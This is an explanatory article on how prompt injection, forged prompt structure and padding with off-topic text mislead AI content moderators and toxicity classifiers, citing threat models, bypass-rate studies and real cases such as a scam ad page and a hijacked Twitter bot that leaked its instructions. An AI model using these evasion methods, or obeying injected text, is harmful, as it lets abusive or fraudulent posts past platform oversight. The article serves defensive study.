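# Prompt injection and off-topic text against AI content moderators

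## How an AI moderator reads a post, and how added text can mislead it

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a platform's rules and removing or restricting whatever breaks them. Large platforms receive more posts than people could read, so software called an *automated moderator* makes most of these decisions. For years, this software consisted mainly of word lists and statistical models trained on labelled examples. Platforms are now adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because these models can apply a written rule to a post.

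A user writes part of what the AI moderator reads, and can add text to a post solely to change the verdict. *Prompt injection* occurs when the model treats text inside the post as part of its own instructions or task. Unrelated text that contains no instructions can also shift the verdict, and is called *non-sequitur text*.

### One comment through the pipeline

A hypothetical comment under a news video about a new housing block reads, "These people are vermin and someone should clear them out." It contains no slurs or swear words. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, lists the tools that the platform might apply to such a comment. Engineers usually start with the check that takes the least computing.

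The word filter compares the comment with a list of banned terms and their variants. The comment passes because the list doesn't include "vermin", which also appears in harmless comments about rats. Banning the word would remove a good deal of pest-control advice.

The next step is a *trained classifier*, a model that learns from labelled examples to score text for harm. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) describes a well-known one, Google's Perspective, which learned from comments rated by crowd workers and scores new ones from 0 ("healthy") to 1 ("very toxic"). Suppose the classifier gives the vermin comment 0.62, a score that suggests harm but isn't conclusive.

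The platform then sends the post to a *policy-prompted moderator*, a language model that reads it together with written rules and returns a verdict. If a rule forbids comparing an ethnic or religious group to animals, the model has to work out who "these people" are. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, is one such moderator. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes it as trained to reason from whatever policy the operator supplies. A *guard model* is a language model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, often using categories its makers fixed in advance. Qwen3Guard, from September 2025, has nine categories, including violence, personal information and copyright violation. The terms overlap, since gpt-oss-safeguard was trained as a guard model and is used as a policy-prompted moderator.

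On TikTok, a post becomes visible if the automated systems find no violation. If they find a possible violation, they remove the post when confidence is high and otherwise pass it to a human reviewer, who in this case would probably take the comment down. Its author can appeal, and a second review sometimes changes the result. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

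Posts that the software passes get much less checking than posts it removes, because the author of a removed post has a reason to complain. A passed post may never reach a human reviewer unless a user reports it or it becomes popular enough for TikTok's systems to send it for another review. An attacker therefore needs to fool the software only once.

### What the platforms say they now do

TikTok wrote in the same filing, dated April 2026, that it is "starting to use" language models to scale and improve moderation. It also uses models that process video to extract factual claims for human moderators to assess.

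Meta has gone further, using language models to screen posts it was "highly confident" broke no rules so that reviewers could spend their time elsewhere. WYSU (2025) reported that the company described this use in May 2025 and wrote that the models were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas. This use is the most exposed to manipulation, because the model's approval keeps a post from human review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* described plans to move to newer models over the next few years and reduce human review wherever the work is easy to automate. Meta (2026) announced the wider deployment in March, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirmed that the new tools use large language models.

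It is harder to tell how far the change has gone. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) called it an experiment in which each model would take over only after it had beaten the existing systems in every test, and people would still decide appeals against disabled accounts. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that by June language models had taken over half of all requests for human review, and that Meta aimed for them to handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

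Opinions of the result differ. Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes that statement alongside employees who call the change a mess and complain of wrongly removed posts, particularly in languages other than English. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* finds the move promising but says AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language badly. These assessments all concern ordinary posts. Meta says it compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, but does not mention testing the models on posts written to mislead them.

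### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

To turn scores into decisions, the platform picks a *threshold*, the score at which it acts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments break the rules, and the platform flags everything that scores 0.5 or more. The classifier catches 80 of the 100. The other 20 are *misses* (false negatives), and the *clean recall*, the share of harmful posts caught when nobody is attacking, is 80%. The classifier also flags 45 of the 900 acceptable comments, so the rate of *wrong flags* (false positives) is 5%.

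With the threshold raised to 0.9, perhaps 50 harmful comments and 9 acceptable ones still score above it. The higher threshold produces fewer wrong flags but more misses, and no choice of threshold improves both. A platform can use the two thresholds together, automatically removing comments that score above 0.9 and sending the 66 in between to a person, including the vermin comment at 0.62.

Now let the authors of the harmful comments add attack text. If 60 of the 80 that the classifier normally flags at 0.5 get through, the *bypass rate* is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The 20 that it missed anyway do not enter the sum, which makes the figure easy to misread. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, attacked five guard models and reached a bypass rate of 100% on Google's ShieldGemma 2B with the strongest attack. But ShieldGemma had missed 72.0% of the harmful items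 before anyone attacked it, so there was not much left to break. Qwen3Guard 0.6B missed only 10.7%, at the price of wrongly flagging 27.8% of acceptable items against ShieldGemma's 2.8%. (Some of those acceptable items were in the test because guard models tend to over-flag them, so ordinary traffic would probably give lower rates.)

Platforms tend to publish *precision* instead, which is the share of enforcement actions that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems in the EU acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct.

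Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful comments are. In the example, it is 80 out of 125, or 64%, at the lower threshold. If only 1,000 comments in a million broke the rules, the same classifier would catch 800 of them and wrongly flag 49,950 others, so fewer than two flags in a hundred would be right. Automatic removal therefore needs a high threshold. Precision also doesn't count the harmful comments that the classifier misses.

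### Why the rules and the post end up in one stream

A trained classifier takes in only the post. A policy-prompted moderator also needs the rules, so software has to combine the two. Typically, the software pastes the post into a labelled gap in a template that contains the rules, then sends the result to the model as a single text. The model receives that text as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token is to come next. The next token is the verdict, a "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the post is unsafe. An operator who wants a score can calculate it from the same probabilities. Kanwat divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

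Nothing in the sequence forces the model to treat one part as rules and another as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with an older problem, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and careless programs ran them. Parameterised queries fixed that problem by telling the database engine which part is data, so that the engine can never run it as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark the data so that it stands out, but David C regards such measures as additions to a technology that does not itself distinguish instructions from data, and he doubts that anyone will solve the problem completely.

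The comparison with databases also gave the problem its name. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, could abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" and wished for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this might be impossible with the language models of the time. In those first cases the attacker typed straight into the application. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Greshake and colleagues described *indirect* injection, in which the attacker plants text in material that the model will process later. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a request for approval in a CV. Like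 the recruiter's software, an AI moderator reads text from strangers, but it does so all day.

Some newer models keep the operator's rules in a separate "system" role, and their makers train them to rank it above everything else. But this ranking is only a learned tendency, and Kanwat got past gpt-oss-safeguard, which has such a role. Kanwat also cites disclosures of the risk by two makers. Meta warned in the paper introducing its guard model, Llama Guard, that the model may be open to prompt injection. OpenAI reported that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.512, where higher is better, on a test in which a user message tries to hijack the model.

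### Four ways added text causes an error

The crudest addition is a *command*, text that tells the model what to do. It works only if the model follows it, and guard models mostly don't. In Kanwat's tests of five guards, adding only instructions got 20.2% of normally flagged items past ShieldGemma and at most 7.0% past each of the other four.

*Forged structure* is added text that imitates the labels or layout of the moderator's own prompt, with or without a command. The model mistakes the imitation for part of its prompt and judges a harmless sentence supplied by the attacker instead of the actual post. Its judgment of that sentence may be correct. In tests on Shieldstral, a small guard model that accepts written rules, one such forgery cleared all 75 requests that the model normally flagged, while a command cleared none. When Kanwat replaced the harmless sentence with a harmful one in a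 smaller follow-up, the attack stopped working. This is good evidence that the forgery worked by making the model judge the wrong text, not simply by persuading it.

*Dilution* is the fall in a harm score when harmless text surrounds harmful text. If a classifier scored each sentence and averaged the results, a text with one sentence at 0.9 and nine at zero would score 0.09. Real classifiers don't simply average sentence scores, but many reduce a text of any length to one number, and a small harmful part can end up with little effect on that number.

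Irrelevant content can also change a verdict because of its subject or style, regardless of length. This effect is called *distraction*, and the line between it and dilution is blurry. An experimenter can test for it by comparing harmless texts of equal length. If they all lower the score by the same amount, dilution explains the drop, but if subject or style makes a difference, distraction is involved. When Kanwat added harmless filler as a control, Shieldstral cleared none of its 75 requests. Llama Guard 3 1B, however, cleared 41.2% of flagged items when harmless text was added, and it is unclear from that figure alone whether dilution or distraction was responsible.

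Commands and forged structure are both prompt injection, because they lead the model to mistake part of the post for part of its task. A trained classifier has no instructions to override, so only dilution and distraction can mislead it, although the words of a command still count towards its score like any other words. Distraction always involves non-sequitur text. Dilution involves it when the padding is off-topic, but a long, polite and entirely on-topic argument around a single insult can also dilute a score.

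The term "off-topic text" is more useful if it excludes commands, because the two require different defences. Most commands would otherwise count, since they are also literally "unrelated to the post's message". *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* points out that current defences assume an injection arrives as an instruction. A filter built on that assumption would miss a paragraph about gardening because it contains no instruction.

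False claims are harder to classify. A post may say that somebody has already checked and approved it, and the model might treat this as true, though the claim is neither an instruction nor off-topic. So far this method looks weak. The same work cites a 2026 study by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. In Kanwat's tests on Shieldstral, four kinds of forged approval got between 6% and 19% of 200 flagged items cleared. A forged approval formatted like the moderator's own output counts as forged structure, while one written in ordinary prose counts as prompt injection only if the model treats it as part of the task.

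### Jailbreaks and misspellings

*Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines jailbreaking as using crafted prompts to get a language model past its safety guardrails so that it produces prohibited output. A jailbreaker is the model's user and wants text from it, whereas someone trying to get a post past a moderator never converses with the model and only wants it to mislabel text that already exists. A model that always refuses to write a threat can still fail to flag one that somebody else wrote. The terms get confused because guard models are often used to monitor chatbots. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a category called Jailbreak, which *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* used to look for prompt injection because it was the nearest label available.

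Disguised spelling is an older technique than prompt injection or off-topic text. It alters the harmful words themselves, which prompt injection leaves intact. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues put a full stop inside an insult, and Perspective's toxicity score for the sentence dropped from 90% to 15%, though a person would still recognise the insult. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano confirmed the weakness on thousands of distorted comments the following year.

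### A post that quotes an injection

The 2017 work also found the opposite error. The classifier scored "It's not stupid and wrong" at 83% for toxicity, nearly as high as the insult the sentence denied, because it reacted to the words without accounting for the negation. Quoted prompt injections pose the same difficulty. Willison and David C both quote injections word for word to warn developers, and a reader might well paste either article into a discussion forum.

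Prompt injection is defined by what the model does with the text, so that post counts as injection only if the model obeys the quoted order instead of treating it as a quotation. This is true even though the author is innocent. Either way, the post cannot be a miss, because it breaks no rule and passing it is right, even if the model does so for a bad reason. It also doesn't count toward the bypass rate, which includes only harmful posts.

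The more likely harm is that the post is wrongly flagged. An *injection detector*, a separate filter that looks for prompt injection before the moderator reads the post, may well flag the quoted words, and a platform that removes everything the detector flags will remove posts by people who write about security. An author might also quote an injection in good faith and then abuse a colleague later in the post. If the quotation leads the model to allow the abuse, the harm is worse. Prompt injection has then caused a miss though nobody attempted an attack, and the platform's logs would look much as they do after a deliberate one.

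## Establishing who would attack and what they have tried

A *threat model* describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. An operator should write one before choosing a defence, because a filter that stops a prankster may not stop someone who sells fake goods for a living.

### What each attacker wants and can do

Kanwat's tests of guard models assume that the attacker writes only the content inserted into the moderator's template. The operator controls the model, its instructions, the question it answers and the threshold for flagging content. Kanwat does not cover images, video or attempts to stop the model from working.

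That is enough for a laboratory study, but a platform also needs to know what attackers learn from each attempt and how many attempts they get. The last two columns of this table contain assumptions, which a platform should replace with figures from its own logs.

| Attacker | Goal | What they control | Feedback (assumed) | Attempts (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troll | Get an abusive post seen, or make the moderator look foolish | Their own posts and profile | Whether the post appears, usually within minutes | A handful per account, but new accounts are cheap |
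| Scam advertiser | Keep a fraudulent advert running long enough to make sales | The advert and the web page it links to | Approval or rejection, sometimes with a reason | Dozens, until the platform closes the account |
| Coordinated campaign | Spread one message widely | Many accounts and many versions of the message | Which versions stay up | Hundreds or thousands |
| Someone who wants another person's post removed | Get an acceptable post taken down | Their own reports and replies, but not the post | Whether the post disappears | One report per account, more with help from friends |

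The person in the bottom row wants the moderator to flag a post wrongly, while everyone else wants it to miss a violation. Kanwat's model doesn't cover this person, who did not write the post. They can inject text only if the moderator reads reports or replies together with the post. Otherwise they have to rely on false reports, which need no injection. The damage can be hard to undo. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI.

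Scam advertisers have the most space for injected or off-topic text, because an AI reviewer may read the linked page as well as the advert, and the advertiser controls what that page says and how long it is. They also make money when an advert is approved. In April 2026, Google's threat analysts noted that attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits, and that AI agents are already lowering the costs. This reasoning fits advertisers and paid campaigns better than trolls, who may spend hours on an attack that earns them nothing.

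The number of attempts can matter more than the quality of any one of them. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for five attempts and 98% for 200. Real attempts are not independent, since a moderator that rejects one version of a post will probably reject a close copy, so the true chance for 200 attempts is lower than the formula gives. Feedback raises the chance, because an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, can drop whatever fails. A bypass rate measured on single attempts is therefore a better guide to the risk from a troll who makes a few attempts than from a campaign that makes many.

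An operator should also plan for a moderator that returns no verdict. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes two live websites with text meant to make an AI system refuse to respond, and suggests that such text could be used to suppress moderation. Neither site is known to have targeted a moderator. But if a platform publishes whatever its model fails to judge, a post that makes the model refuse will be published.

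### The scam advertisement

The closest recorded case to an attack on a working moderator is a web page selling "military glasses". *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, describes the page. It had a fake discount, invented customer comments, and hidden text telling an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the advert. The team first reported the page in December 2025, and to its knowledge nobody had detected a real attempt of this kind before.

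Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on that page, whereas about three-quarters of the pages with injected text in its wider data contained only one attempt. The attackers had labelled their methods in the page's code. They seem to have been working through a list of methods without knowing which would succeed.

There is no evidence that any of the 24 worked. Unit 42 wrote that it was "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" of such an attack succeeding against a deployed advertisement checker. It did not name any advertising platform that reviewed the page, so it is unclear whether an AI reviewer ever read the hidden text.

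Unit 42's heading for the case calls it a "bypass", and some secondary accounts went further. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* files it under "The First Confirmed Case". SoftwareSeni's *IPI in the Wild* states that the page manipulated an AI reviewer into approving the advert, which Unit 42 never claimed. It also misreports Unit 42's figure for the share of pages with a single injected prompt as the share of pages "with no other content". An operator who sees the advertisement case in a slide deck should assume it came from an account like these until someone checks.

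Unit 42 also sorted the injected text in its data by purpose. Getting past AI content moderation came third at 9.5%, behind making a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%) and destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 doesn't give a total, so 9.5% could be 2 cases out of 21 or 190 out of 2,000. The percentages count attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

### How common injected text is on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The researchers searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches and, after checking them, rejected more than half as false alarms, many of them tutorials and articles that only quoted an injection. The remaining 12,075 matches were on 9,676 pages, or about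 eight in every million, at 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers found further examples through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. They searched specifically for injected text, so these examples add variety but do not help estimate how common it is.

Very few of the 12,075 injections came from the kind of person a moderator deals with. Site operators wrote 80.6% of them. Users wrote 220, or 1.8%, in places such as comments and forum posts. Another 2,124 were in material that outside contributors had supplied to a platform, such as job postings, all on just 25 hosts.

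Most of the injections also had purposes other than evading a moderator. The largest group, 8,894 of the 15,387, was meant to disrupt or degrade any AI system that read the page, usually by making it produce rubbish. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, and some injections had more than one purpose. None of the study's six categories covers evading a moderator, though some of the 2,632 injections with no clear purpose might have been meant to do so. Unit 42's 9.5% looks high by comparison. A security company's data probably contains more malicious sites than a general archive does, which could explain part of the gap.

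Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 injections at random, presented each page in four formats and asked 13 language models to summarise it. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it. The models were summarising pages, not judging posts, so these figures don't measure how often injections would bypass a moderator.

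Google's analysts searched more pages but published fewer numbers. They searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The analysts published no counts, so the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. They found little sophistication in the injections, and many of the people who wrote them seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks.

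Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, published ten verified examples from live websites in the same week as Google's post. He lists advertisement review and moderation among the systems at risk, but none of his examples is an attempt to get a post or an advert approved. He doesn't say how many pages the company scanned, so the examples can't be used to calculate a rate.

All of this work largely misses social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling, including most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X. Google acknowledges the omission, adds that people have already seen prompt injections on social media, and promises a separate study. Khodayari and colleagues also warn that their data may under-represent social media feeds, and they call their count a lower bound because a search for known phrases misses disguised, non-English and unfamiliar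 ones. Such a search would also miss non-sequitur text. Eight pages in a million is therefore a fair minimum for explicit commands on the open web, but we can infer almost nothing from it about Instagram comments.

### Résumés and a court filing

Job applicants have an obvious motive to mislead automated screening systems, and some try. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 paper by Akdemir and Levy, two researchers at the job site Indeed, includes examples from real résumés. The applicants hid instructions to AI systems where a recruiter would not see them, generally asking for a glowing assessment.

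The researchers then wrote ten injections of their own with the help of a language model. They tested them on five OpenAI models, each with 24 ways of building and protecting the prompt, for 1,200 experiments. The models scored how well each résumé met an employer's criteria, from 0 (no evidence) to 4. Before any attack, 34.3% of the scores were 0, and an injection counted as successful if it clearly reduced that share. The best setups resisted all ten injections. The o4-mini model needed no special protection, while the less advanced gpt-4.1-mini needed explicit warnings and a defence designed for the task.

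That is encouraging for anyone running a moderator, but every arrangement faced the same ten texts. An applicant who sends out one résumé and hears nothing back has little chance to improve on such texts, while a scam advertiser who gets a rejection notice each time can keep revising. The real résumés show that applicants have tried this, but not that it got anyone an interview.

The résumés are also relevant to a dispute about whether attackers coordinate. Sewani saw the same templates on several websites and took them as a sign of "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases, but said that their data did not show coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated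 campaign. Akdemir and Levy say the applicants' hidden instructions were often popular phrases shared online as a way to "game the system". Strangers who copy the same tip will produce the same template, so repetition alone is weak evidence of a campaign.

In a court case from the summer of 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer, who was suing a medical company in Connecticut, filed a motion containing nearly invisible instructions for any AI model reading it to agree with him. According to Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the instructions had no effect because the court used no AI to process documents. Someone at the court found them after noticing odd blank areas on the page. The plaintiff called the filing an "audit" of the court's systems and told Koebler that either an AI system would read the text or nobody would ever discover it.

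The judge issued a 14-page sanctions decision. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that the plaintiff hid more text in later filings, including one on the morning of his hearing. It also reports that a Brazilian labour court had fined lawyers for a similar attempt earlier in the year. Getting caught evidently doesn't deter everyone. Attackers often don't know whether an AI system will read their text, but adding it in case one does takes almost no effort.

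### The Twitter bot

The best precedent for a confirmed success by trolls is from September 2022, within days of prompt injection getting its name. Remoteli.io, a website that lists remote jobs, ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply positively to posts about remote work. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported that a few users found they could make the bot repeat ridiculous phrases by adding commands that had nothing to do with jobs. The trick spread, hundreds of people tried it, and the bot shut down. Gizmodo also covered the episode, and Willison preserved some of the exchanges, including one in which the bot revealed its original instructions and another in which it threatened to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

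The episode is useful for the feedback column of the threat model because the bot answered in public. Each user saw at once whether a command had worked, and others could see and copy it without anyone organising them. A platform that shows users the moderator's written explanation of a verdict gives trolls some of the same help. The episode doesn't show how often a current moderator would fail, because the bot didn't judge content and GPT-3 is now very old.

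A more recent attack succeeded against a platform's AI, though again not against a moderator. Hutchinson (2026), in *Hackers continue to exploit Meta’s AI agents*, reported in June that hackers had tricked Meta's AI chatbot into giving them control of other people's Instagram profiles, apparently even after Meta had worked on a fix. The hackers talked to the chatbot directly, so the attack was closer to jailbreaking than to planting text in a post. Its success was also easy to recognise because the owners lost their accounts.

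A successful attack on a moderator leaves much less visible evidence. The post appears like any other approved post, and an outsider who finds injected text in it can't tell whether the text changed the verdict or the moderator would have missed the post anyway. Unit 42 could read the scam page but had no access to any reviewer's decision about it. The lack of confirmed successes is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A platform is better placed to find out because it can rerun the post through its moderator without the injected text.

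## Choosing a trained classifier: what off-topic text does to its score

Using a trained classifier avoids prompt injection, because it does not follow instructions and can only produce a score. But off-topic text, such as a paragraph about gardening, still affects that score.

### Why harmless text lowers the score

A classifier that scores each sentence of a post and averages the results can miss a harmful post if its author adds harmless text. For example, a platform that flags posts at 0.5 or above would flag a post whose only sentence is harmful and scores 0.9. If the author adds a harmless sentence that scores 0.05, the average falls to (0.9 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.475 and the post passes, even though the harmful sentence hasn't changed.

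With *k* harmless sentences, the score is (0.9 + 0.05*k*) / (1 + *k*), which approaches 0.05 as *k* grows. A stricter threshold doesn't help much. At 0.2, the author needs five harmless sentences instead of one, and the platform also flags every acceptable post that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

Real classifiers are more complex than a plain average. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) describes a common design in which a network turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. The classifier then takes the average of all the lists, the largest value at each position, and a weighted average whose weights it has learned. A final small network turns these three summaries into a probability. Padding dilutes the plain average, as in the toy example, but a strong signal from one insult can survive in the largest values.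 BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many classifiers build on, instead gathers the whole text into one summary and learns how much each word should contribute.

A single word can therefore move a real score much further than an average would allow, so the toy example explains why scores tend to fall but not how far. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, added a swear word to the sentence "You are great", and Perspective's toxicity score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *No offence, Bert*, added one positive word to an insult in Vietnamese, and a classifier's score fell from 0.996 to 0.008.

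Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the weakness to classifiers responding to how prevalent hateful material is in a post, when the task is to detect whether any is present. Adding ordinary text to a hateful post doesn't make it acceptable. Spam filters had the same problem by 2005, when researchers described "good word attacks" that padded spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Padding doesn't affect a list of banned words, because a banned word counts however much text surrounds it, but such a list would have missed the vermin comment.

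### How large the effect was in tests

The 2018 study rebuilt seven hate-speech models from earlier papers, trained on Wikipedia comments and tweets. The researchers added 10 to 50 random common English words to each hateful post and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Because they changed only the hateful posts, any fall in F1 came from hateful posts that the models had caught before and now missed.

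Off-topic text lowered the scores of six of the seven models, by very different amounts. Two models that read text as short runs of letters fell from 0.75 to about 0.5. One neural network fell from 0.69 to 0.18, while another with the same design but different training data fell only from 0.76 to 0.64. The seventh model's score barely changed, apparently by luck, because most of its training tweets were labelled "offensive but not hateful" and everyday words don't point towards that label.

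The researchers also tried adding words that were common in the non-hateful training posts. These lowered one network's F1 from 0.70 to 0.15, while common English words lowered it to 0.27. Both kinds of padding had the same range of lengths, so the extra drop is a sign of distraction. The choice of words made almost no difference to the letter-based models, which looks more like dilution.

Kurita and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They padded comments with harmless words copied from the comments themselves, so their test measures dilution without any off-topic text. A BERT classifier's recall fell from 91.4% to 88.2% on Wikipedia comments and from 72.1% to 65.0% on tweets. The paper's abstract reports a loss of more than 50% "in some cases" for padding and disguised spelling together. Disguised spelling caused most of that loss. On its own, it reduced BERT's recall on the Wikipedia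 comments by a third, while padding reduced it by less than 4%.

Berezin and colleagues studied messages in which one part is meant for the human reader and the rest for the software. They tested 14 openly available English models, further models in seven other languages, and two commercial services. Adding nine positive words was enough to bring almost every model's score below 0.5. One English model needed 23, and another still gave a high score after 252.

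These results sound worse than they are, because the researchers mostly tested each model on a single short insult. When they attacked a whole set of comments, adding 50 words lowered the F1 of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, only from 0.80 to 0.79, but adding 15 sentences lowered it to 0.44.

Perspective's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85 between the first added word and the sixteenth, still far above any usual threshold, so the paper's own numbers hardly support its claim that Perspective is vulnerable too. Over the same range, the "stable" version of OpenAI's moderation model dropped from 0.64 to 0.27 and the "latest" version from 0.95 to 0.72. Perspective did, however, return an error when the added words were in another language.

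### Retraining on padded posts

All three teams tried *adversarial training*, in which the developer adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. It worked well against padding that resembled the training examples. In the 2018 study, it brought the six affected models back to within 0.07 of their original F1 when the padding was common English words. It made the seventh model slightly worse.

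The gains carried over poorly to other kinds of padding. After Berezin and colleagues trained DistilBERT on comments padded with words, it missed about a third of the toxic comments padded with sentences. The version trained on sentence padding caught 93% of the toxic comments padded with words, but only 57% of its flags were correct. Kurita and colleagues saw uneven results even when they trained and tested on the same kind of padding. Retraining brought BERT's recall back to 90.4% on Wikipedia comments but left it at 65.0% on tweets.

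Retraining can also make a classifier worse on ordinary comments. Training BERT on both padding and disguised spelling lowered its F1 on unattacked Wikipedia comments from 0.685 to 0.653. Kurita and colleagues had more success when they built a second classifier and averaged its probabilities with BERT's. The second classifier handled disguised spelling better than BERT but was often worse with padding. Without any retraining, the pair caught 72.5% of toxic Wikipedia comments under the combined attack, while each model alone caught about 60%.

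None of these tests involved an adaptive attacker, so the recovered scores are best read as an upper limit on what retraining achieves.

A classifier can perform badly on text unlike its training data, even when nobody is attacking it. When Gröndahl and colleagues tested models trained on Wikipedia comments on tweets, F1 fell from 0.86 to between 0.24 and 0.50. Most of the models that labeled text only as hateful or not hateful also marked the majority of tweets that were offensive but not hateful as hate speech. A classifier chosen for its published accuracy may therefore perform much worse on an operator's own site.

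### What commercial services have missed

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for several kinds of harm, on 574 harmful strings from a public collection. Before any attack, the endpoint failed to flag 197 of them, a recall of about 66%. Other researchers had compiled the strings to test whether chatbots could be made to produce harmful text, so they are not a sample of social media posts. Some may also fall outside the categories that the endpoint covered at the time.

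The team then attacked the endpoint with machine-generated nonsense, and 99.2% of a test set of 554 strings passed. That figure includes strings that would have passed without the attack, but excluding them hardly changes it, because only four or five strings in the whole set were still flagged.

Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*. They put each of 249 harmful sentences of at most ten words inside a harmless customer review, using layout and formatting to make it stand out visually. A moderator that processes text as tokens loses most of that visual information. They tested thirteen systems on these reviews, including commercial moderation services, guard models and general language models, and asked 370 people what they could see.

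With up to three attempts per message, detection fell below 1%, while people recognised more than 86% of the harmful messages. The table shows results for four commercial services when the attacker had only one attempt. The ranges cover five categories of harm, and every service was weakest on plain insults.

| Service | Flagged as a plain message | Flagged after one attempt | Status in December 2026 |
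|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% | Closes on 31 December |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% | Running |
| Amazon Comprehend toxicity detection | 78–97% | 0–5% | Running |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 78–97% | 0–3% | Running |

About 70% of harmful messages got past Perspective when they were mixed with harmless text but had no visual cues. Adding the cues raised this to 99%. Both figures include messages that Perspective would have missed anyway, including 38% of insults.

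The human participants knew they were looking for harmful content, so somebody scrolling through reviews on a phone would probably notice less. But the participants weren't simply guessing, since other groups who saw only harmless texts reported harm about 3% of the time.

The team also tested four openly available BERT-type classifiers, which caught 60% to 69% of the plain messages and 12% to 16% after three attempts. That is poor, but better than the commercial services' results, so paying for a service does not guarantee more resistance to this kind of attack.

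Yang and colleagues offer few ready defences. Moving the threshold on Azure and Perspective gave limited protection and reduced accuracy on ordinary text. Removing the formatting before scoring limits the attack but doesn't stop it. Telling a language model what to look for gave results that depended on the wording of the instructions and generalised badly. The researchers think developers need to build resistance into the model, and that owners of BERT-type classifiers can do this by training on attacked examples, but they give no figures for how well that training works.

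They also chose not to warn the vendors before submitting the paper, reasoning that no single vendor could fix the problem, and promised to notify all six afterwards. They tested the vendors' public interfaces but no live platform, so nobody knows how often such a post would get past a real site's other checks.

### Which of these services still run

OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on 27 October 2025 the company shut down the endpoint that missed 197 strings, along with the "stable" and "latest" versions that Berezin and colleagues had tested. It names omni-moderation as the replacement. It also lists 23 October 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the language models in the 2026 study.

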